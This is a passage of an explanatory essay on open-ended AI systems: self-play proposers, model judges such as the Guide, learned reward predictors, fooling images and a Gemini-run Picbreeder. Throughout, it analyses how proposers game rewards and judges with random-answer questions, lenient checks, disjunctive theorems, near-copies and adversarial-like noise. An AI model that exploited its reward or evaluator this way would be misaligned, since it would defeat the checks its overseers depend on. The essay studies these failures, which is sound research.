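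OMNI-EPIC removes part of that protection. A language model now writes the description and the code that the judge reads, so a trivial task could pass because its description is elaborate. The system also shows the judge only the ten most similar tasks, and it measures similarity from the same text and code. If a near-copy has different wording and scenery, the original might not be among those ten.

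OMNI-EPIC keeps its proposer, Claude 3 Opus, fixed throughout the run, and discards rejected tasks without using them to teach the model which tasks the judge approves. The judge's mistakes should therefore stay at roughly the rate expected of any imperfect filter, unless the archive amplifies them.

Tasks with lenient success checks could accumulate in the archive, because the proposer imitates the tasks it finds there. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a fifth of new tasks have a check that is too lenient, and that robots pass lenient checks 90 percent of the time and sound ones 50 percent of the time. The lenient tasks then make up 31 percent of the tasks learned in the first round. If the proposer generates new tasks in the same proportion, the lenient share of learned tasks rises to 45 percent in the second round and 59 percent in the third. This could happen even if no model intends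 it and no robot trains on the checks. The judge of interestingness might not prevent it, since each lenient task could be new. Runs of about 23 tasks are probably too short to reveal such a trend.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if researchers trained a task generator to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting, the judge might eventually stop being a good indicator of interest. They cite Goodhart's law, writing that any model's flaws will show once something optimizes against it. They propose updating the judge with human ratings as often as necessary, much as developers use human feedback to train chatbots. The people who supply those ratings would then be part of the selection step, so an outside check would need other raters, whose ratings are never given to the judge.

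## Self-play that rewards learnable problems, and what a model judge adds

Zhang and colleagues warned against training a task generator to satisfy a judge, and researchers have since built such a system. It uses self-play, in which a language model acting as proposer writes problems and a model acting as solver tries to solve them. Reinforcement learning usually trains both. Most self-play methods reward the proposer for learnable problems, and one adds a model judge that rates the problems' quality.

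The proposer's reward is the selection step in self-play because it determines which kinds of problem become more common. Every reward also changes the proposer's parameters, so a flaw in the reward changes the problems the proposer writes next. This differs from OMNI-EPIC, where a rejected task left the proposer unchanged.

### Three rewards for a learnable problem

The solver attempts each problem several times. Let *p* be the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If all attempts fail or all succeed, training has no better attempts to strengthen over worse ones, so the proposer should earn nothing. A simple reward for the range in between is

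*p*(1 − *p*)

It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. It also equals the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) favors harder problems. Its proposer receives a reward of 1 − *p* if the solver's success rate *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for any problem that the solver gets right sometimes but not always.

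| Solve rate *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are used in place of learning progress because measuring progress requires training the solver on a problem and testing it again, whereas estimating a solve rate takes only a few attempts. These substitutes work if an uncertain outcome means that the solver has partly learned a skill, but outcomes can be uncertain for other reasons.

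### A question decided by a coin toss

Suppose the proposer asks whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and the checker tosses a coin to mark each attempt. The solver will be right half the time whatever it answers, and training won't change that. The proposer therefore keeps receiving the maximum value of *p*(1 − *p*) while the solver learns nothing. This is the noisy television problem again, with the proposer able to choose the source of noise.

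One repair is to keep the stored answer the same every time. If it is always "heads", a solver that sees the question often enough learns to answer "heads", *p* rises to 1, and the proposer no longer earns a reward for that question. The solver has still memorized a useless fact.

Zhao and colleagues determine the correct answers by running code. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and Python computes the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The system rejects programs that cause errors, use banned packages, or give different outputs in two runs. Two runs are a weak test of randomness, because a program that outputs the result of one fair coin toss would pass half the time unless the package ban had already excluded it.

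Even a perfect test of randomness would leave a related loophole open. A program can scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is odd or even. The answer is fixed and Python can confirm it, but the solve rate on each new input stays near 0.5. The reward of 1 − *p* can pay even more for a guess among several options. If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward is

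1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight attempts, guessing between two options earns 0.50 on average, and guessing among four earns 0.65. The proposer is prompted to write something different from earlier examples, which discourages repetition but doesn't test whether the solver can learn anything.

Absolute Zero's results suggest that such questions did not dominate. Its training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Neither the proposer nor the solver writes the benchmarks, so they are an independent check on the solver, but they don't measure what share of the proposer's problems was useful.

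Chen and colleagues' method can more easily reward questions with random answers, such as how a coin toss will land. In arithmetic and algebra, they store no answer and treat the solver's most common answer as correct. A coin-toss question earns the proposer full reward whenever the solver's attempts disagree and at least two of them match. Training then reinforces the majority answer, so the solver would probably come to give the same answer every time, such as "heads", and the proposer would stop earning the reward.

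For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests and earns full reward if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. It could therefore earn full reward with four easy tests and one mistaken test that every correct program fails.

The trained solver still improved on separate test problems, from 79 to 95 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 percent on linear equations. A comparison run that rewarded only answer format reached 55 percent on the equations, so much of the gain there may have come from formatting.

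### Formal verification as an outside check

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, tested how much a reliable checker contributes. Their proposer writes formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program must do. The solver writes a Rust program and a proof. The verifier, Verus, accepts the pair only if the proof establishes that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests cover only a few.

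This proposer's prompt contains earlier specifications, labeled from easy to impossible according to the solver's latest results, and a request for a new one of a given difficulty. The proposer is not trained with a reward.

When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its solutions, including those Verus had rejected, the share of problems it solved in one attempt fell from 65.6 to 31.8 percent on their main benchmark and by more than half on the other two. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average result by only 5.6 percent, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by 10.6 percent. Training only on verified solutions therefore mattered much more than targeting the right difficulty, although the labels controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded in 55 percent of attempts at specifications requested as easy and 36 percent of attempts at those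 requested as hard.

Verus checks the solution against the specification, but the proposer writes the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, for example, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The exercise would be nearly worthless even though the proof was valid. Getting good problems as well as correct solutions therefore requires some other test of the problems.

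### The Guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge called the Guide for this. OMNI had already paired learning progress with a model judge, but here the judge's score is part of the proposer's reward.

The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The proposer, solver and Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

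1. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem in the collection.
2. For each theorem it has never proved, the proposer reads that theorem and writes a related one that should be easier.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
4. The Guide compares each new theorem with the unsolved one and scores it.
5. Training strengthens the solver's correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. It also updates the proposer, using the learnability reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

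The learnability reward is 1 − *p*, but it drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of the round.

The Guide rates relevance to the unsolved theorem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if it has none. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise, the score is

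relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A directly useful lemma with one simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 out of a possible 8. A conclusion that strings together several unrelated alternatives gets 0, and because the two rewards multiply, no level of difficulty can compensate.

Bailey and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove, and the estimate was 7 percent higher for self-play. Self-play also proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never proved, though it ran for about twice as many attempts.

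After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had also proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per theorem. This comparison favors the small model, because its total includes every theorem it proved at any point in training.

### Collapse without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues then tested variants with parts of the design removed. Lean checked the proofs in every variant, so the share of original theorems proved is an independent check on both the proposer and the Guide.

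| Variant | Proposer sees an unsolved theorem | Guide | Proposer trained | Original theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% (estimated limit) |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | 65.5% (estimated limit) |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | More than the baseline, fewer than without the Guide |
| No unsolved theorem | No | No | Yes | No more than the baseline |

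Without the Guide, after about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to produce far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. These extra theorems gave the solver more to train on but did not help it prove more of the original ones. More than 80 percent of the new theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent in the original collection, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

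A reward based on solve rate may favor statements joined by "or" because their difficulty is easy to adjust. To prove "A or B or C or D", the solver needs to prove only one of the four. If only one is provable and the solver picks at random, it succeeds a quarter of the time, regardless of its mathematical ability. Guessing like this would make the problem a version of the coin-toss question that Lean accepts, but Bailey and colleagues don't report whether the solver did so.

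The variant without an unsolved theorem did worse. Its prompt asked for any theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but its reward depended only on the solve rate. The proposer learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but Bailey and colleagues call them "completely useless" for proving more of the original theorems. So asking for interesting theorems in the prompt did not prevent the collapse.

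This variant also lacked the Guide, so it is fairer to compare it with the no-Guide variant, which did much better. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem therefore seems to have helped more than the judge did.

The Guide's contribution to the final result is less certain. It raised the estimated limit by 1.6 percentage points, while estimates from random halves of the data varied by about 1.1 points. The full method was ahead throughout training, but each variant appears to have been run only once.

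The evidence that the Guide prevented the collapse into long alternatives is clearer, though its rubric penalizes exactly those features. A simple program that counted uses of "or" might have had much of the same effect, but Bailey and colleagues did not test one.

Freezing the proposer also prevented collapse, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote and had less and less to learn from.

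The solver caused a different failure. With one common training method, its answers became almost identical across attempts, so most solve rates were either 0 or 1. A reward based on solve rate works only while the solver's attempts vary, so the proposer then earned almost nothing and stopped learning, even with the Guide in place.

### Did the proposer game the Guide?

Bailey and colleagues report no case of the proposer exploiting the Guide in the main run. The Guide's average score stayed high throughout, while the solver kept proving more of the original theorems. If the proposer had found a serious flaw in the Guide, scores would probably have stayed high while progress on the original theorems stopped.

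However, before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long test, read the proposer's theorems, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The main run therefore doesn't show how a judge would perform without such corrections.

The final rubric still leaves room for exploitation. A neat theorem with no connection to the unsolved one can score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the combined reward is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5. A directly useful lemma that the solver proves in four of eight attempts also earns 7 × 1/2 = 3.5. The proposer could therefore make up for irrelevance with difficulty. The consistently high Guide scores suggest that it didn't do this on a large scale.

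The Guide did not learn during the experiment. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a judge that learns, because the kinds of problem that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the judge to give high scores to invented theorems whose targets the solver proved soon afterward. This would tie its scores to results that Lean has checked rather than to a fixed idea of elegance.

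### Artificially complex theorems

Self-play systems drifted toward needless complexity before the Guide existed. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that one system needed filters to remove inelegant theorems, and that another wrote longer conjectures when its designers wanted deeper ones. They also explain why counting proved theorems can hide this problem.

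Chen and Li picture mathematics as a network in which two theorems are neighbors if every prover in a given class is about as likely to prove one as the other. They consider a proposer that starts from known theorems and moves to random neighbors, and prove that if the network is well enough connected, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially. But those theorems could all be closely related, such as longer and longer arithmetic problems.

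So they also count what is within reach. For a number of steps *τ*, they define

*K*_τ = all theorems within *τ* steps of one that the solver can already prove

For example, two solvers might each be able to prove six theorems. If the first solver's theorems all belong to one cluster and the second solver's are spread over two, the second has more new theorems within reach.

Chen and Li then design a proposer that prefers neighbors leading to different parts of the network. The proposer would discourage the endless arithmetic without judging elegance. It also compares theorems with one another, as the flatbread recipes required. But the theory assumes that a program can find a theorem's neighbors efficiently, which may be hard in real mathematics.

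### PROPEL: a learned predictor as the reward

Solve rates are quick to measure for short puzzles but not for large programming tasks, where a single attempt can take tens of minutes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the solver with a small classifier while training the proposer. Its method, PROPEL, first measures the solver's success on a set of tasks, then trains the classifier to recognize useful ones. In the code experiments, useful tasks are those the solver gets right one, two or three times in eight attempts. The classifier's score becomes the proposer's reward.

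The classifier scores each task from the internal activity of a frozen language model processing it. Training never alters this model, so the proposer can change the score only by writing a different task.

After training, Wolf and colleagues ran the real solver on new tasks. For one solver, the share of useful code tasks had risen from 10.1 to 20.0 percent, so the proposer had not merely learned to exploit the predictor's errors. This is surprising because the predictor was right only about 65 percent of the time on a balanced test where guessing would score 50 percent. A proposer trained with the real solver reached only 14.0 percent and needed more than twice as many solver attempts.

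The tasks also became much less varied. For that solver, about 74 percent of them ended up being about sorting. Wolf and colleagues tried to prevent this by training two predictors and using the lower score. The last column of the table is a rough estimate that assumes useful tasks are spread across topics in the same way as all tasks.

| Solver size | Proposer | Useful tasks | Share on the most common topic | Useful tasks on other topics, per 1,000 |
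|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Untrained | 10.1% | 32% | 69 |
| 3 billion | One predictor | 20.0% | 74% | 53 |
| 3 billion | Lower of two | 17.3% | 69% | 54 |
| 7 billion | Untrained | 5.3% | 29% | 37 |
| 7 billion | One predictor | 12.6% | 67% | 41 |
| 7 billion | Lower of two | 9.8% | 54% | 46 |

With the smaller solver, the proposer produced twice as many useful tasks, but probably fewer useful ones on topics other than sorting, its most common topic. This is copying, as in the flatbread example. The reward permits it because each new sorting task can be exactly as difficult as the reward requires.

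That may also explain why the second predictor helped so little. Taking the lower score penalizes tasks that only one predictor overrates, but both can correctly rate a sorting task as useful. The fall from 74 to 69 percent for the smaller solver is within the margin of error. The fall from 67 to 54 percent for the larger solver is more convincing, but in that case the second predictor also reduced the share of useful tasks.

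Wolf and colleagues also trained a second predictor on tasks that the first had overrated. In a small experiment, this kept most of the gain without the same collapse.

### Equal solve rates, unequal value

Even a perfectly measured solve rate doesn't show what a problem is useful for. Suppose a solver gets two problems right half the time, one about date formats and one about remainders in division. The second is probably worth more if the aim is to improve at competition mathematics, but every reward based on *p* gives them the same score. *CompassPlay* (2026) makes this objection and proposes a reward that depends on what the solver would learn.

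The direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on some new problems and see whether it improves at the skills that matter. This is expensive, so *CompassPlay* estimates the effect from gradients. A gradient describes how the error on an example changes as the model's parameters change, and training uses it to decide how to adjust them. Let *g* be the gradient for a new problem with a correct solution, and *g*_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size *η* on the new problem lowers the error on the reference problems by about *η*⟨*g*, *g*_ref⟩. The proposer's reward is

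*r* = ⟨*g*, *g*_ref⟩ / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is high when training on the new problem would change the solver in the same direction as training on the reference problems. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the proposer from getting a higher reward just by producing large gradients. A coin-toss question should score near zero, because learning to say "heads" is mostly unrelated to solving the reference problems.

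*CompassPlay* first tested this in Absolute Zero's coding setup, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Over three runs with each reward, the new one beat 1 − *p* by 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics, though the mathematics results varied considerably between runs.

The experiment also included a run that trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward. It scored 48.0 percent on mathematics, compared with 47.7 percent for the runs that used 1 − *p*. On coding, the runs with the learnability reward scored 1.9 points higher. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the gain in Absolute Zero may come from solving checked problems, whether or not the proposer learns to write better ones.

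In a second experiment, with Lean theorems, the new reward failed at first. The reference was the solver's earlier proof of a theorem, and the proposer saw that theorem in its prompt. The proposer could most easily match the proof's gradient by writing the same theorem again. By round 75, 96 percent of the new theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies. In an audit of an earlier round, 77.5 percent were identical to the original except for names and spacing.

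Multiplying the reward by 1 − *J*, where *J* measures the overlap in wording between the two theorems, brought the share of near-copies below 0.5 percent. The solver then proved 2,031 of the original theorems, compared with 2,010 when the reward was 1 − *p*. It reached 2,010 with 40 percent less computing time. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than 1 − *p*. Each result comes from one run.

In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them. Bailey and colleagues' proposer saw the theorem it was supposed to help with, and the Guide's rubric could give even an exact copy up to 3 points out of 8. But the solver had never proved that theorem, so unless it happened to succeed on the copy, the solve rate would be zero and the proposer would earn nothing.

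## Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people

In self-play, training can teach a proposer to exploit its reward. Evolution can also exploit a judge, even when nothing is trained, as Ofria found in Avida. This is especially easy to see in experiments with evolved images, because anyone can look at the winning images. Picbreeder also has a record of what people chose when they were the judges, which most open-ended systems lack.

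### Images that fooled a classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) evolved images that AlexNet would classify with high confidence. AlexNet is a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes, such as starfish, baseball and remote control. The archive held one image for each class. The program repeatedly picked a random image from the archive, mutated it and ran AlexNet on the result. If AlexNet gave the new image a higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's current image, the new image replaced the current one.

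Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was 88 percent, similar to that for real photographs, and many images scored above 99.99 percent. But a person would not have guessed the class from most of the images. The team called them "fooling images."

Someone who knows the class can often see what AlexNet responded to. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. AlexNet had learned only to tell the classes apart, so an image needed the features that distinguish its class but could leave out the rest of the object. Many images repeated the same feature, and removing some of the repeats often made AlexNet slightly less confident.

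The program encoded these images as small networks that draw regular patterns, as Picbreeder did. When it mutated individual pixels instead, the median confidence was only 22 percent after 20,000 generations, although it still found images that scored at least 99 percent for 45 classes. The encoding that let people breed a skull therefore also made AlexNet much easier to fool.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend against fooling images by putting 9,000 of them into an extra class and training a new network on the enlarged collection. The new network's median confidence in images evolved to fool it was only 11.7 percent. But it had partly learned to recognize the method used to draw the images. It put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the extra class, so as a judge it would have rejected nearly two-thirds of these pictures, which people had chosen to breed. Retraining didn't help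 a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, evolution still found unrecognizable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 percent confidence.

The second defense was to average the confidence of three networks with different designs. Within 4,000 generations, evolution found images with an average confidence of at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. In a related test, the researchers evolved images for one network and showed them to another with a different design, which gave about a fifth of them the same label. Networks trained on the same photographs evidently share some weaknesses, so a second judge is only partly independent of the first.

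### The Innovation Engine

Some of the evolved images resembled their class, including a strawberry, a bagel and a computer keyboard. Because of this, Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of search for open-ended creation in a system they called the Innovation Engine.

An Innovation Engine counts a picture as new if a trained network recognizes a new type of thing in it. If novelty search compared images pixel by pixel, it would reward endless static. In the first version, the network was a classifier with 1,000 classes, and the search kept the highest-scoring picture in each class.

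Lehman, Risi and Clune report in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* that a competitive university art show accepted the resulting pictures and gave them an award. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) lists strawberries, TVs and donuts among the recognizable ones. The award-winning pictures and the fooling images thus came from much the same search, and the classifier labeled both with nearly full confidence.

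Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method to three-dimensional objects. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidence scores, so an object had to resemble the class from every angle to score well. They then asked 23 people 20 questions, each of which named a class and showed three evolved objects to rank by resemblance to it. The classifier had given one object more than 95 percent confidence for that class and another about 20 percent, while the third scored highly for an unrelated class. People mostly ranked the objects as the classifier did, and they never collectively put the unrelated object first.

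The search did not use the volunteers' answers, so they were an independent check, but one that was easy to pass. Volunteers could choose a blue and orange pattern over an evolved banana as the best likeness of a starfish without seeing a starfish in it. The questions also covered only classes for which evolution had produced high-confidence images.

The first Innovation Engines also used a fixed standard of interestingness, because their 1,000 classes were chosen in advance. A vision-language model does not need such a list, because it can respond in words to any image. It should also have learned something about what people find interesting, as Zhang and colleagues argued for language models in OMNI.

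### How people bred pictures

Picbreeder needed no classifier because people chose which images to breed. A visitor saw 15 images and selected one or more as parents, which the program mutated and mixed to produce the next 15 (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). Visitors could publish images they liked, and anyone could then "branch" a published image, which means continuing its evolution in a new session while the original stays in the archive. In one example, a user took 40 generations to breed a landscape from a random start, and branching from it produced another landscape in 14 more.

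The site stored each image as a compositional pattern-producing network, a small neural network that calculates the color of one point at a time. Its inputs are the point's coordinates *x* and *y* and its distance *d* from the center. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. In between, it combines simple functions such as sines and bell curves. For example, if

brightness = *e*^(−*x*²)

the image is a bright vertical band that fades equally to the left and right, because *x* and −*x* give the same value. If the brightness is sin(20*d*) instead, the image is a set of concentric rings, and raising the 20 to 30 moves all the rings closer together.

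A single mutation can therefore change a whole picture in a coordinated way. Other mutations add functions and connections, so the pictures can become more complex over generations. But when Secretan and colleagues bred networks by selecting at random, the images had structure but did not resemble anything. The faces and animals on the site were there because people had selected them.

Branching also meant that visitors did not have to agree. A similar website, Living Image, needed 300 votes for each new generation and completed only 25 generations in 14 months. Picbreeder's goal was instead to collect pictures that interested at least one user. When Stanley presented *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had been running for seven years and had almost 10,000 evolved images and more than 1,000 users.

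### A model takes the visitors' place

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the website and gave the visitors' job to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model. Each session has three steps:

1. The model looks at 100 images from the archive and either branches one or starts from random images. The 100 consist of 20 each from the top-rated, the best-rated recent, the most-branched, the latest and a random selection.
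2. For 20 generations, the model looks at 15 images and picks the parents of the next generation. It can also turn color on or off and change the strength of mutations.
3. The model publishes one image and gives it a title.

Once the archive held 100 images, a fresh copy of the model rated a sample of them from 1 to 5 after every five publications. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions, each with a different random seed. By default, the model could see only the current step and the previous one.

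Gemini made every decision that people had made on the website. Its ratings determined 40 of the 100 images that later sessions could branch. No training took place, and a high rating only gave an image more chances to have descendants.

Earle and colleagues describe their agents as having no explicit objective, but the prompt told the model to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". This is an important difference from the original Picbreeder, whose visitors had no such instruction. The prompt directed the search toward familiar objects, though it set no fixed target because the model could choose which object to pursue.

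The researchers also had to use a fixed session length. When agents could publish whenever they liked, they published minor variations in quick succession, even when warned not to. People's sessions averaged 22 generations, but half lasted 11 or fewer.

### Recognizable pictures, but little variety

Earle and colleagues used four measures to compare the archives.

Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 names of common objects. An embedding model, SigLIP 2, places pictures and words in the same space, where a picture of a dog should lie close to the word "dog". The program finds the closest picture for each name and combines the results. The paper describes the score as a distance but treats higher values as better, so the published figures are presumably similarities.

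Visual coverage measures how different the pictures are from one another. The program selects 100 pictures that lie far apart and centers a sphere of the same size on each. The score is the smallest radius at which the spheres together contain the whole archive. If all the pictures fall into 100 tight groups, the score is close to zero.

Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to text. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and a second embedding model converts the captions into positions.

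Tree balance measures how evenly descendants are spread across the branches of the archive's family tree. It is low when most pictures descend from a few favorites.

| Who chooses | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

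The model closed about three-quarters of the gap between random choice and people on semantic recall, but only 3 percent of it on visual coverage. It could evidently breed recognizable pictures, but its archive was hardly more varied than one bred at random. The recall result may also overstate the model's ability, because the model was asked for what semantic recall measures.

Random choice produces the most balanced tree because it favors no image, so a high balance value is not good in itself. The model's low value means it kept branching from the same few images and seldom started from scratch.

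### Copies and near-copies

The default archives were very likely to contain dozens of trivial variations on one form, often a fox or a fishbone-like shape. Copying got worse when the model could see only the current generation. Earle and colleagues report that agents with little context often published the same image, or slight variations of it, dozens of times. Without any memory, visual coverage fell to 0.527, well below the coverage from random choice.

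The design made copying easy because each generation included exact copies of its parents. An agent that kept choosing the same image could publish it unchanged after 20 generations. The website worked the same way for people, but the model began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so having already published a picture could not make it less likely to choose that picture again.

Agents that could see ten earlier steps favored a different subject. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Earle and colleagues' interactive companion page, shows the highest-rated images from one of these runs. All are soda-can lids seen from above, with titles such as "Pop Top" and "Photorealistic Can Top", and all are rated 5.00. The model rated images in samples from the archive, so it could have given the lids lower ratings for being repetitive. Instead, it rated them highly, so the agents choosing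 which images to branch from saw more lids.

As with the flatbread recipes, nothing is wrong with any one lid, and the lids are among the most refined images in the experiment.

The coverage scores can miss this kind of copying. If an archive has 150 very different pictures, adding 1,850 copies of one of them leaves the radius unchanged, because the spheres already contain the original. Copies lower the score only by using up sessions that could have produced something else. Earle and colleagues also tried a measure that averages how closely each picture matches its nearest object name. They warn that a system could game this measure by endlessly reproducing one recognizable picture, and agents without memory did score best on it.

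The model also moved in smaller steps than people did. Earle and colleagues compare the ancestors of two similar cars. In the human archive, the published lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. In the model's archive, it went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. Nobody looking for a car would have kept the frog, so the comparison resembles the argument about stepping stones, though it covers only one pair of lineages.

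### Noise, memory and personalities

Earle and colleagues tested three ways to make the archives more varied.

| Change to the default setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| All selection steps random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
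| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Full memory and a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The simplest change was to add noise. Replacing a quarter of the model's selection steps with random ones raised both coverage scores and left recall about the same, but the pictures were less sharp. More noise than this lowered recall. The family trees also stayed unbalanced, so the pictures looked more varied but were still closely related. Even when every selection within a session was random, a few recognizable forms appeared, apparently because the model still chose what to branch.

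Remembering one earlier step helped the agent a great deal, but remembering more made the results worse, even though a longer memory should let an agent notice that it is repeating itself. With ten steps, recall was no better than under random choice. Earle and colleagues suggest that the extra images overload the model, or that it reinforces its own earlier decisions.

In the full-memory setting, the model could still see the 100 archive images when it published, and it was prompted to find the most similar one and explain how its own choice differed. The flatbreads showed why this comparison with the rest of the archive was needed. The archives were about as varied as in the default setting, but the pictures were more abstract and noisy, and recall was lower. The experiment changed the memory and the instructions together, so it cannot separate their effects. A full-memory run that produces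 about 10,000 images costs around $10,000.

For the third remedy, another language model wrote 1,000 personality traits, and each session began with one drawn at random. One agent acted like a plumber looking for leaks, and another was drawn to the texture of overlapping feathers. With only ten personalities, variety didn't improve. An agent searching for the red of terracotta clay filled part of the archive with nearly identical swatches of that color.

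More personalities worked better. With 100, recall matched the human level and visual coverage rose to 0.659. The reason may be that a larger group made agents build on pictures they would not have chosen. Near the end of a run with ten personalities, each has published about 200 of the 2,000 images, so a sample of 100 images contains roughly ten of its own. With 1,000 personalities, each has published about two, so only about one sample in ten includes any of its own work.

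### Unreadable patterns

With 1,000 personalities, between 10 and 20 percent of the archive consisted of dense, mostly gray patterns in which Earle and colleagues could see nothing recognizable. These patterns were almost absent from the other settings they tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earle and colleagues liken the patterns to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model detect something that isn't there, and the companion page compares them to Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images.

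Nobody designed these patterns to fool Gemini. An image spread if one agent chose it over 14 others and later agents branched it. Earle and colleagues think some patterns may have served as hubs, which several agents modified until each could find its own preference in them. An agent looking for "jealousy" or the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon can probably find it more easily in a dense texture than in a picture of a car.

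Some agents may have chosen noise because they were following instructions rather than exploiting the search, since one personality is drawn to bad television reception and another to magnetic tape errors. But the main prompt still asked for familiar objects, and the patterns did not meet that request. Two smaller Gemini models also drifted toward dense noise in tests comparing models, which suggests that odd personalities are not the only cause.

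The patterns may also have distorted one of the measures, semantic coverage. The archives with 1,000 personalities scored 0.734 on it, and the human archive scored 0.730. The difference is well within the margin of error, but taken at face value, the scores mean the model's archives depicted at least as wide a range of things as the human one.

Semantic coverage is based on captions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that chose the pictures. If Gemini captions one meaningless texture as a storm and the next as a crowd, the captions will be far apart even though neither picture shows anything. In an archive of 2,000 images, 10 to 20 percent is 200 to 400 captions, and that many captions about unrelated subjects could raise the score by themselves, because it depends on how far the worst-covered caption lies from the 100 selected ones.

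People still scored higher on visual coverage (0.681 to 0.665), which does not rely on captions. SigLIP 2 was also not used to choose the pictures, so it is a better check than Gemini. It is not fully independent, though, because images evolved to fool one network sometimes fool others.

Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, reports in a short announcement, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, that varied personalities brought some runs close to or level with the human archive in semantic diversity. This accurately describes the scores, but the scores do not yet establish that the pictures were comparably diverse. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same image several times. If the captions of a pattern keep changing while those of a fox or a can lid stay the same, the pattern's contribution to coverage is probably spurious. Another test would be to remove the patterns and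 recalculate the score.

### Other models and missing raters

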